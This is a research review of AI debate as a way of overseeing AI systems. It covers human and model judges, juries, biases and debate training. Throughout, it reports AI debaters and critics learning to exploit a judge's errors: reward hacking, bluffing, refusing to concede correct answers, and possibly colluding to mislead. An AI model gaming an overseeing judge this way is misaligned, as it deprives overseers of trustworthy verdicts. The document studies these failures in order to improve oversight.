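| 20% | 70% | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| 80% | 40% | 29% | 20% |

A jury does better than a single judge when misleading arguments are rare. When most debates contain one, the jury does worse, because it is more likely than a single judge to make the mistake that most judges make. An experimenter who picks ordinary questions will mostly get results like those at the top of the table, but a debater that benefits from winning has a reason to look for misleading arguments, which would move the results towards those at the bottom.

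*Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols* (Voudouris, Witte and Akata, 2026) also argues that a judge's systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, according to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. A jury might reduce the risk if its members have different biases, but adding jurors who share the same bias doesn't help. Voudouris and colleagues care less about a judge's average accuracy than about its accuracy on the hardest claims a debater could steer the argument towards. If a debate narrows to one claim, a dishonest debater may need to find only one that judges reliably get wrong.

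### Judges who already believe something

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Rahman, Issaka and colleagues recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics as judges. They used 121 claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. Each judge first said whether a claim was true or false, then questioned either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant over three rounds, and answered again. The models had reference sources to cite, and the consultant argued for the right answer about half the time.

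The table gives the percentage of right answers before and after, from 448 debates and 448 consultancies.

| Judges | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2 → 71.1 | 63.4 → 56.0 |
| Sceptical | 62.0 → 69.0 | 59.3 → 64.3 |
| All | 63.2 → 70.1 | 61.4 → 60.0 |

Mainstream and sceptical judges both gained about seven points from debate. Debate finished 15.2 points ahead of consultancy for the mainstream judges and 4.7 points ahead for the sceptics, but the 4.7-point lead and the difference between the two leads could both be due to chance.

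Much of the larger lead comes from the mainstream judges' poor results in consultancy. When their first answer was right and the consultant argued against it, they kept it only 39.5% of the time, compared with 60.9% for the sceptics. Perhaps the sceptics also trusted the consultant less.

Debate also gave judges a better sense of how much to trust their own answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the judge is right and 0 if not. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always states 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, so after consultancies they would have scored better by stating 50% every time.

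Debate corrected 62% of the wrong first answers that judges held with low confidence, but only 33% of those they held with high confidence.

The two groups started with almost the same accuracy, so a judge's general view of COVID-19 did little to predict which claims they got wrong. For example, someone who rightly believes that masks work may wrongly reject the claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones. The experiment therefore shows that debate helps people with different outlooks, but it provides less evidence about people whose outlook leads them directly to the wrong answer.

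*Humans Correct Their Judgments* comes closer to testing that. Each of its ten topics has a true and a false general belief, and the false one makes the wrong answer to the debated question more tempting. For example, someone who thinks nobody has built a reliable supersonic aircraft is unlikely to accept that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s. The researchers collected 507 human decisions in five experiments, and about half the judges started with the false general belief. The main comparison between debate and consultancy uses 172 of these judges.

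| Judge's general belief | Method | Judges | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Debate | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| False | Debate | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| True | Consultancy | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
| False | Consultancy | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |

The debate judges' overall rise from 41.3% to 57.6%, mentioned earlier, was significant, but neither belief group's gain was significant on its own. The consultancy judges went from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose by 16 points.

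The debate judges started ten points lower and so had more wrong answers to correct, but that can't easily explain the whole gain. If the 23 who changed their answers had done so without regard to the truth, about 13 or 14 would have moved to the right one, but 19 actually did. Still, the final score was 53 right out of 92, which is not clearly better than guessing, and the nine-point lead over consultancy could also be due to chance in groups this small.

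### Model judges with and without beliefs

The same debates had mixed effects on model judges. When the researchers added no belief, GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, a just significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, but the drop was not significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%.

Most of the models were far more accurate than the human judges before reading the debate, so they probably knew many of the facts from their training. People could learn something new from a debate, but a model that already had the right answer mainly risked switching to a wrong one. The results therefore don't show that people are better judges than models. GPT-5.2 was right more often before reading the debate than the people were afterwards.

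The researchers also gave models a true or false general belief in their instructions. With a false belief, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. The researchers told the models to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons, so a model that kept its false belief may have been playing the role well.

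Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o judges the profiles of their human participants, including age, education, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. After debates, these judges were right 78.5% of the time when the debaters also knew the profile and 77.3% when they didn't. The human judges were right 70.1% of the time, and GPT-4o judges without a profile were right 69.8% of the time.

It is tempting to conclude that the profiles made the model judge more like a person, but the figures point the other way. After debates, the model agreed with the corresponding human judge 66% of the time with a profile and 68% without one. Why the profiles raised accuracy is unclear. It is mildly reassuring that debaters who knew the judge's profile didn't mislead it more, but nobody had trained them to use that knowledge. (The team also ran debates about climate change, only with model judges.)

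### Speaking order

A judge's false belief helps only the debater whose answer fits it. Biases toward longer arguments, or toward arguments made at a certain point in the debate, can help either debater, so they may cancel out over many debates, but they can still decide the verdict in a single one.

When debaters take turns, the second speaker gets an extra reply. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, the 2025 study of debaters' beliefs, found that a model judge significantly favoured the second speaker. This is compatible with the earlier result that taking turns did not significantly change accuracy. Suppose the correct side wins 80% of debates when it speaks second and 50% when it speaks first. If the order is random, it wins 65% overall, as it might with a judge who has no order bias. But the random order would decide many individual verdicts and, in training, the rewards based on them.

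When debaters write their statements simultaneously, neither gets an extra reply. The experimenter can also show the judge each round's statements in both orders and average the verdicts. When debaters take turns, the statements can't be swapped because the second responds to the first, so the experimenter has to hold another debate with the other side opening.

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found the opposite order effect in people. Their 369 judges each read one AI debate about who had committed the crime in a detective story. The judges were right 63% of the time when the correct side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. They chose the first speaker's suspect almost as often when that suspect was innocent (59%) as when the suspect was guilty (63%).

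However, there were only four stories, and the correct side always opened in two of them and the wrong side in the other two. If the innocent suspects were more convincing in the stories where the wrong side opened, the same figures could appear without any preference for the first speaker. Either way, the average over both orders is about 52%, so being right gave a debater almost no advantage here.

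### Length and style

Liu and colleagues designed the experiment mainly to test style. They rewrote one side's arguments to exploit one of four biases: being swayed by early information, missing faulty logic, respecting jargon, and preferring longer answers. Sometimes they rewrote the correct side and sometimes the wrong one, and they left the opponent's speeches unchanged.

Rewriting one side's arguments moved verdicts towards that side by an average of 8.6 percentage points (plausible range 2.9 to 14.2), whether or not the side was right. The estimates for individual biases range from 7.1 points for faulty logic to 11.1 for length, but none is significant alone, so the experiment can't show which bias matters most. The longer arguments also contained one more supporting reason, so judges may have responded partly to content.

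The researchers kept a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six model judges in the intended direction and moved none the other way. The estimate is therefore probably too high for an ordinary writer who happens to use jargon. It may be more realistic for a trained debater, because training also favors whatever sways the judge.

An effect of this size can determine whether debate is worthwhile. In the earlier example with unequal debaters, that required the correct side to win more than 75% of disagreements. If the correct side would normally win 80%, and only the wrong side uses such a style, the correct side's win rate falls to about 74%. The fall is smaller than 8.6 points because the style changes fewer verdicts when one side is already well ahead. If both sides use the style equally well, the correct side's win rate may not fall at all.

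Only 30% of the judges could identify which side the researchers had rewritten. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. People may discount a trick once they notice it, or some judges may have named the side they had already rejected, since they were asked after giving their verdicts. Judges whose written explanations focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. Liu and colleagues suggest giving judges checklists that direct them to the evidence, but they haven't yet tested this.

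Model judges have similar weaknesses. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), swapping the order of two answers flipped 32% of verdicts from a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, and 12% to 15% of verdicts from the stronger MiniMax models. With the stronger judges, a measure of how easily meaningless padding sways the judge fell from 0.55 to about 0.13.

Word limits are the usual way to control length, but they don't address jargon or bad logic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* allowed 100 words per turn, and *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* allowed about 200.

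### Whether a jury helps

A jury can average out mistakes only if its members make different ones. For *n* judges whose errors have a correlation of *ρ*, the number of independent judges they are worth is roughly

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*).

*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 among copies of Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 among copies of MiniMax models. Seven copies are equivalent to 1.04 independent judges at a correlation of 0.95, and to 1.35 at 0.7. Predictions that treated the judges as independent were typically wrong by 8 or 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for the correlation were within one.

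Juries of different models do not fully solve this. They also did worse than independent errors would predict, and *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found no jury that reliably beat its best single judge. The paper examined 83 cases in which one model had been confident and wrong. In 82 of them, the middle verdict of three other models was the same wrong answer. (Some of these may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the judges look more alike in error than they are.)

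*SLMJury* (2026) found that 60% to 65% of mistakes among its three best small judges came from accepting a wrong solution. In a proposer-critic debate, a jury whose members shared this tendency would favour the proposer even when the critic was right.

Human judges' errors seem to be more independent. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* formed 72 juries of three from people who had read the same debate, and took a majority vote. The juries were right 43.1% of the time before the debates and 62.5% after. The final figure is close to the 61.3% expected from three judges who err independently and are each right 57.6% of the time, as in the single-judge experiment. Giving confident judges more weight raised it to 65.3%.

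Talking to each other didn't make these judges more accurate. In a separate experiment, groups of two to four discussed a debate for up to ten minutes, and their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%.

Discussion among model judges could do harm. The researchers gave some members of each panel a true general belief and the others a false one, then let them discuss the debate. The table shows that outnumbered judges in uniform panels gave up right answers more often than wrong ones.

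| Panel | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 25.8% | 17.7% |
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 16.5% | 8.6% |
| Three varied judges | 18.7% | 25.8% |
| Seven varied judges | 11.1% | 27.8% |

The researchers suggest that incorrect views may be more persuasive in panels made up of copies of the same judge, but the evidence is weak. The difference was not significant in a comparison of three-judge panels that controlled for the judges' confidence. Panels of copies differed significantly from varied panels only when there were seven judges. The judges with false beliefs may also have followed their instructions more rigidly.

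The clearest pattern is that judges conform to the majority. In panels of three copies of the same model, judges in the minority changed their answers 25% of the time, and judges in the majority 8%. When the panel had to agree, minority judges changed their answers 54% of the time, and the panels' accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0%. But discussion raised the accuracy of panels of seven varied judges from 58.3% to 64.3%. These judges differed in both their models (five in total) and their personal profiles, so the experiment can't show which kind of variety helped.

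When a debate has real stakes, the evidence favours asking several different judges to decide separately and then counting their votes. It doesn't show how well such a jury would do against a debater trained to find the errors its members share.

### When the debaters outgrow the judge

Judges may make more mistakes as the systems they oversee become more capable. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured this by pairing judges and debaters of different strengths. They took each model's general ability rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and calculated separate Elo ratings for its skill as a judge and as a debater. The debates lasted three rounds and used 20 questions from each of four datasets.

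On three of the four datasets, more capable models were better judges but, as debaters, were no better at defeating a judge. On the fourth, general ability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues had expected that greater capability would not help debaters, because the two sides work against each other and extra skill on both sides should cancel out. Khan and colleagues, however, had found that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate. Neither experiment found that stronger debaters made the judge worse.

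Engels and colleagues estimate that oversight by debate succeeds 51.7% of the time when the debaters are 400 Elo points above the judge in general ability (an expected win rate of 91% on Chatbot Arena). That is barely better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin.

Debate's high success rate among the four oversight games that Engels and colleagues compared is also less impressive than it looks, because guessing almost never wins the other three. In those games, the overseer succeeded in 9% to 14% of cases at the same distance.

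The 51.7% estimate is extrapolated to a 400-point gap from lines fitted to the results, since the strongest and weakest models in the experiment were only 274 points apart. The debaters' line is nearly flat, so the estimate is low mainly because a judge that far behind is weak, not because the debaters are strong. If that pattern continued, a judge of fixed ability could keep its accuracy as debaters improved, and developers could gain more by improving the judge. But these debaters had only instructions to win, and the pattern may not continue once models have learned what a particular judge gets wrong.

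A judge's overall strength also doesn't fully explain how much debate helps it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments* suggests that debate may work best when the gap in strength between judge and debaters is moderate, because Claude Sonnet 4 may have been too close to the debaters to learn from them and the small models too weak to follow them. The researchers call this tentative, since they didn't vary the gap directly. Their human judges don't easily fit this explanation, because they probably knew less about these subjects than any of the models did, yet they gained from the debates while Gemma-3-4B lost 25 points.

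## Whether the advantage survives training to win

Researchers told nearly all the debaters described so far to win but didn't train them to. Training could change the results, because a debater rewarded for winning will repeat whatever wins. It will become more truthful if being right and explaining why works best, or better at exploiting a mistake the judge keeps making if that works best. A debater can learn both at once, and researchers can't tell from theory which it will learn faster.

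Models are usually trained to win debates by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers, gets a reward for each and becomes more likely to give answers like those with the highest rewards. In self-play, one model plays both sides and learns from both. Reward hacking means getting more reward by exploiting faults in the scoring, without getting better at the task. When the reward depends on a judge's verdict, reward hacking is the same as judge exploitation.

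### What a verdict pays for

Take a proposer-critic debate about a hard question, with invented figures for how often the judge accepts the proposed answer:

| | Right answer | Plain wrong answer | Wrong answer with a trick |
|---|---|---|---|
| No critic | 85% | 35% | 80% |
| Critic that exposes flaws | 80% | 20% | 25% |
| Critic that fools the judge | 15% | 10% | 10% |

Without a critic, a model that can't yet solve the problem gains 50 points by learning to solve it and 45 by learning the trick. The trick earns slightly less, but it may be much easier to learn and may work on thousands of other questions. A critic that exposes flaws cuts the gain from learning the trick to 5 points and raises the gain from learning to solve the problem to 60.

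In the last row, the critic is the one exploiting the judge, who now rejects almost everything. Right answers still earn 5 points more than wrong ones, so the model may keep improving, though slowly. If that difference disappeared, training would no longer favor right answers over wrong ones.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) reports an extreme case of training without a critic. A small model answered school mathematics problems with little room to reason, and was trained on its own judgments of its answers. The share of its answers that it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share that were correct stayed near 20%. Models from other families also accepted more of the wrong answers than before. Making the judge commit to its own answer before judging cut its acceptance of wrong answers to about 1%. But this depends on the judge being able to solve the problems alone,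 and debate is meant for cases where the judge can't.

### The first attempts

In 2023, Anthropic trained versions of Claude 2 to debate hidden-passage questions. Each debater wrote a single statement without seeing its opponent's, and its reward depended on how strongly the judge favoured its answer over the other. The researchers trained the judge at the same time, using the correct answers to 1,586 questions, and tested the debaters and the judge on 500 other questions.

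The debaters learned to win, and the judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7%. A second judge, which trained on the same questions but never read a debate, stayed at about 67%, so the first judge had probably learned something about weighing arguments.

Better debaters did not cause that rise, however, because both accuracy figures average over the same mix of weaker and stronger debaters, and only the judge differs. Training made the debaters more persuasive, but the researchers found no strong relation between the debaters' skill and the judge's accuracy.

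In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) got a clearer result by keeping the judge fixed while they trained the debater, a small open-weight model called Llama 3 8B. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo that they had first trained on human verdicts from earlier debates.

They trained the debater as follows:

1. At each turn, the model writes two alternative speeches for the same side.
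2. The researchers play out the rest of the debate from each speech.
3. They record how confident the judge ends up in that side.
4. They train the model to prefer the speech that led to more confidence.

They also trained consultants, who had no opponent, to persuade the same judge. The correct answers played no part in either reward.

The debater won 31% of its debates against other versions of itself before this training and 67% afterwards. The judge was right four percentage points more often when two copies of the trained debater argued than when two copies of the untrained one did. The consultants also became more convincing, and the judge sided with them 50% of the time instead of 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve.

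After training, the debater quoted 96% more words, while the consultant quoted 70% fewer (a barely significant change) and mostly repeated itself in its second speech. Arnesen and colleagues then showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had no special training as a judge. Its assessments of which debaters were strongest almost perfectly matched the original judge's (a correlation of 0.98). For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, so the consultants may have learned what persuaded one particular judge.

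Rebuttals don't seem to explain debate's success here. The judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% after reading two consultants' speeches side by side, though neither consultant had seen the other's speech. Debates with one turn each, and so no chance to reply, worked as well as debates with two. An opponent may instead have helped during training, when a speech without evidence would look poor next to one with plenty.

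This was a favourable test for debate, because the story will usually contain better quotations for the right answer. The debater was also a much smaller model than its judge. Only the debater had access to the story, but it may have been unable to find subtler faults in the judge's reasoning.

### Training on problems with nothing hidden

In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a harder test. A model in roughly the same class as Gemini 2.5 Flash solved competition mathematics problems, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite judged whether its final answers were right. The researchers hid no text and assigned no answers, and they kept the judge the same throughout.

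The model also played the critic, with the same weights but different instructions. The solver and critic split each reward according to the judge's votes. The researchers compared this with two other ways of training the same model. In one, the judge read the solution without a critique. In the other, a program rewarded the model whenever its final answer matched the known one, which gave a rough upper limit on what a judge could achieve. In the two methods that used a judge, the researchers used the known answers only to measure progress.

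The critic matters only for its effect on training, and the team compares it to a defence attorney who makes the strongest case for the client, guilty or not. The critic may therefore lie. It differs considerably from the honest opponent in the original argument for debate, because its job is to attack the solution even when the solution is right.

Plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves most solutions, so the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient to see whether the solver was fooling the judge:

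MCC = (*TP* × *TN* − *FP* × *FN*) / √((*TP* + *FP*)(*TP* + *FN*)(*TN* + *FP*)(*TN* + *FN*)).

*TP* and *FN* are the numbers of right solutions that the judge accepts and rejects, and *FP* and *TN* are the numbers of wrong solutions that it accepts and rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

Suppose a model writes 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are right. Early in training, the judge accepts 630 of the right ones and 60 of the wrong ones, so the average reward is 69% and the MCC is 0.69. Later, the model still gets 700 right, but the judge accepts 693 of those and 270 of the wrong ones. The average reward has risen to 96%, and the MCC has dropped to 0.22. A developer who saw only the reward would think training was going well.

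Similarly, without the critic, the reward kept rising while the judge's MCC fell, and the solver's accuracy peaked and then declined. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions used one tactic unrelated to mathematics. The judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With the critic, the MCC held up for much longer and the accuracy levelled off near its peak.

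| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge who reads only the solution | 72.6% | declined |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% | held |
| Known answers | 77.3% | levelled off |

Debate closed 2.1 points of the 4.7-point gap between the judge alone and the known answers, about 45%. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate has the higher peak at 99.9%, but they warn that this is too high because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent. They had three runs without a critic, four with one, and one with the known answers.

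The steadiness matters more than the two-point difference. Developers can tell when accuracy has peaked only if they have the right answers, and then they wouldn't need a judge. A developer who trains without a critic could therefore stop too late and end up below 72.6%. But debate took longer to reach its peak, partly because only half of each batch trained the solver and the researchers had to lower the learning rate to keep training stable with two players.

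### Why tricks spread so quickly

The same experiment gives a reason to expect that models will learn to exploit the judge faster than they learn to be truthful, unless something prevents it. When the model trained on the known answers, it did much better on the problems it had practised than on new ones. When it trained on the judge's verdicts, the difference in reward between practised and new problems was much smaller. This contrast was stronger when the model trained on only a fifth of the problems.

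Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's faults are much the same from one question to the next, while a mathematical skill helps only with certain problems. If so, a model could learn a trick from a few questions and use it on all of them. They say they don't fully understand the difference, but this explanation fits how quickly tricks took over when there was no critic.

Changing what the judge saw didn't solve the problem. Asking it to choose the better of two solutions sped up reward hacking, because its preferences depended on things other than correctness. Asking the solver for short numbered steps, which should have been easier to check, lowered the peak and made the later decline worse.

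One test gave some evidence that the correct answer keeps its advantage during training. The researchers instructed the solver to give wrong answers. Its accuracy started much lower, but reinforcement learning raised it to about the usual peak, both with and without a critic. The researchers think that ignoring the instruction and solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. But an instruction is easy to unlearn, and they didn't test a model that had acquired a tendency to mislead during earlier training.

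### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only with the word limits on critiques, and limits of 50, 100 and 150 words gave similar results. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic won on almost every problem and the solver's accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think that, with current models and rules, debate training by default teaches players to exploit the judge unless developers restrict them.

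The critic has two advantages. It reads the solution before it writes, so it can tailor its attack, while the solver has to prepare for every possible attack. It also gets a higher reward whenever the judge rejects a solution, even a correct one. When the researchers instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, it often did so early in training. Later it rarely conceded that a solution was correct, and behaved just like a critic instructed to attack.

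Within the word limits, the critic's best method was to point out steps the solver had actually skipped or failed to justify. It also quibbled over the wording of problems and used emphatic language, especially under the 150-word limit. The judge still worked through the mathematics carefully, which was enough to keep the solver's reward tied to correctness.

The judge did worse when the researchers weakened it by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve a problem by itself. The critic then relied mostly on bluffing, and the judge often believed it. The judge's verdicts were most reliable when it read a solution, a critique and the solver's rebuttal, less reliable without the rebuttal, and least reliable with the solution alone. With all three, the weakened judge trained a solver almost as accurate as the one the normal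 judge trained with a critique but no rebuttal.

The extra rebuttal gave no advantage with the normal judge in preliminary tests. Rebuttals had also made little difference to how well judges labelled answers in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, which didn't involve training. They may matter mainly when a judge has to depend on the debaters, which is the situation debate is meant for. But the rebuttals were flawed as arguments, because the solver copied the critic's emphatic style and added accusations of its own.

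### Knowing the answer and getting it across

The critic stopped improving fairly early. To find out whether it had reached the limit of its ability, Kenton and colleagues kept the solver fixed and trained only the critic, this time using the known answers. One version was rewarded for saying correctly whether a solution was right, and another for getting the judge to reach the correct verdict.

The first version learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but the second improved only slowly. So the model could recognise the truth on these problems but had trouble learning to convince the judge of it. This counts against the assumption that a debater with the right answer can justify it well enough. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too reluctant to change its mind, but they haven't tested either explanation.

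Part of the difficulty may be that the judge had to rule on the final answer rather than the reasoning, and flawed reasoning can still lead to a correct answer. For example, a solution may contain two sign errors that cancel out. A critic who points to the first has found a real mistake, but the final answer is still right. A judge who accepts the objection can't tell whether the answer is correct without working it out independently, which removes much of the efficiency that debate has in theory.

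Ordinary debate training also never requires the critic to have this skill. The critic always argues that the solution is wrong, and it can do well by finding real mistakes or by inventing them. A reward for convincing the judge of the truth would be better, but it requires knowing the correct answers.

### Better answers from a worse judge

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment by another team, which also used reinforcement learning, mathematics problems and a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver became more accurate during training, but reward hacking got worse as the critic learned to fool the judge with baseless objections.

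Kenton and colleagues attribute some of the difference to what each model could do before training. The other team's model could already solve most of its easier problems and recognise most correct solutions. Kenton and colleagues think this is why the team limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens (words or parts of words), to leave it something to learn. Their own model had to learn both to solve harder problems and to criticise solutions. They also used more capable models and trained all of the model's weights. With so many differences, nobody can tell which one kept their judge reliable, and their word limit on critiques may have mattered as much as any other.

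A model can learn the truth from a judge who is getting worse. In the last row of the invented table, the judge accepts 15% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. If 70% of answers are right, the judge's verdicts are correct only 37.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss. But right answers still get slightly more reward on average. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that studies debate training, also argues that the judge's signal only has to be informative on average.

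This is a reason not to judge debate training by the judge's accuracy alone. The remaining difference isn't much of a safety margin, though, because a slightly better critic could remove it.

### Is a trained critic necessary?

In 2026, Arcadia Alignment looked for a cheaper way to study these effects. For each question, a model wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. This cost about $500 per question with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater. The researchers then imitated training by selecting among the finished texts, as Khan and colleagues had done with best-of-*N*.

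Selection works by drawing *n* solutions at random, with replacement, and keeping the one that the judge likes best. If a solution ranks *k*th from the bottom among *N*, the chance of ending up with it is

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*.

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of being drawn in a single draw and an 18% chance in ten. The researchers could select critiques the same way, but kept those that most lowered the judge's opinion of the solution.

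Suppose the judge gives solution X a 90% chance of being right and solution Y 80%. After reading the strongest critique of each, the judge lowers these to 20% and 70%. The higher-rated solution is therefore X without a critic and Y with one. If X was wrong but looked good, the critic has corrected the choice.

The main tests used 28 questions in programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs, chosen because the model often got them wrong. On the programming questions, selecting solutions with the judge alone made them more convincing but less accurate. On the puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Adding a critic generally improved results. A rebuttal helped further on programming and puzzles but made results worse on proofs, where letting the solver think longer worked better.

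Surprisingly, choosing the strongest critiques made almost no difference overall compared with using ordinary ones from a model instructed to attack. If that held in real training, much of the case for self-play would disappear, because developers could train the solver against a fixed critic and avoid one that learns to exploit the judge.

Kenton and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion. In their preliminary runs, training against a fixed critic did no better than training without one, and they think the critic must learn alongside the solver. The two findings may be compatible. Selection picks from solutions that already exist, whereas a solver in training can adapt to a fixed critic over many steps and learn what the critic misses. Arcadia's researchers acknowledge that their method can't detect a trick that a model learns on some questions and applies to the rest, and Kenton and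 colleagues' results suggest that exploitation spreads this way.

The samples are also small, and the estimates become less precise as selection gets stronger, so the experiment could easily miss a small benefit from a better critic. According to a follow-up comment, averaging over several ordinary critiques accounts for much of the gain, and looking for the most damaging one adds little except on programming questions with a rebuttal.

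On five of the ten programming questions, the stronger critiques were better at finding an input on which the program fails. One faulty program used a formula that happened to match the example in the problem. A weak critique covered several small cases without finding a failure, and the judge still gave the program a 59% chance of being right. A strong critique included a case where the formula gives 6 but the critique's own calculation gives 4, and the judge's estimate fell to zero.

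The program was wrong, but so was the calculation of 4. The weak critique worked through the same case and got 6. The correct average is 5 steps. The walk starts at the centre of two branches and takes one step to reach the first end. It then returns to the centre and picks a branch at random, repeating this until it reaches the other end, which takes four more steps on average. The formula does fail in this case, so the judge's verdict was correct, but the judge relied on a wrong number to reach it.

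On another question, even the strongest critiques didn't include a failing input, and selecting among them made the result worse. Pressure to win then favoured whichever unsupported objection the judge found most convincing.

### Rules that models fail to learn

Better rules might give honesty a larger advantage, but a model still has to learn to play by them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried to train small models (1 to 8 billion parameters) on a version of prover-estimator debate, the protocol that protects the honest side against obfuscated arguments. The models debated reading-comprehension questions, and stronger models checked the final subclaims.

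The prover and estimator learned very little. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward was mostly negative. The prover often broke a claim into subclaims that had little to do with it, and the estimator tended to give the subclaims probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage.

Guan and Hou conclude that good incentives in theory don't guarantee that models can learn the intended behaviour. But their experiment provides little evidence of how a more capable model would respond to the incentives, because the prover hardly changed during training. They also trained the estimator to match the checkers' verdicts, whereas in the theory it competes with the prover for reward. And they had to keep the debates short, so they never tested the long obfuscated arguments that the protocol is meant to defeat.

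### Tasks without an answer key

All these experiments used questions with known answers, but debate is meant for tasks without them, such as open-ended research. Kenton and colleagues expect judges to find it harder to recognise plausible but wrong arguments in such tasks than in mathematics.

One suggestion is to train small models with a small judge and measure the results with a much stronger model that takes no part in the training. This could reveal when the small judge is being fooled, provided the stronger model doesn't share its blind spots. The method can't be used on the most capable models, because no stronger model exists to check them.

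Training also helps only if both sides try to win. Two copies of a model could cooperate to mislead the judge if they already shared an aim, and Kenton and colleagues accept that debate offers no guarantee in that case. They propose starting debate training while models are still unlikely to cooperate in this way, so that each copy gets used to exposing the other. Preventing debaters from exploiting the judge is a separate problem. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, which appeared two months after Kenton and colleagues' experiment, still lists it as unsolved.
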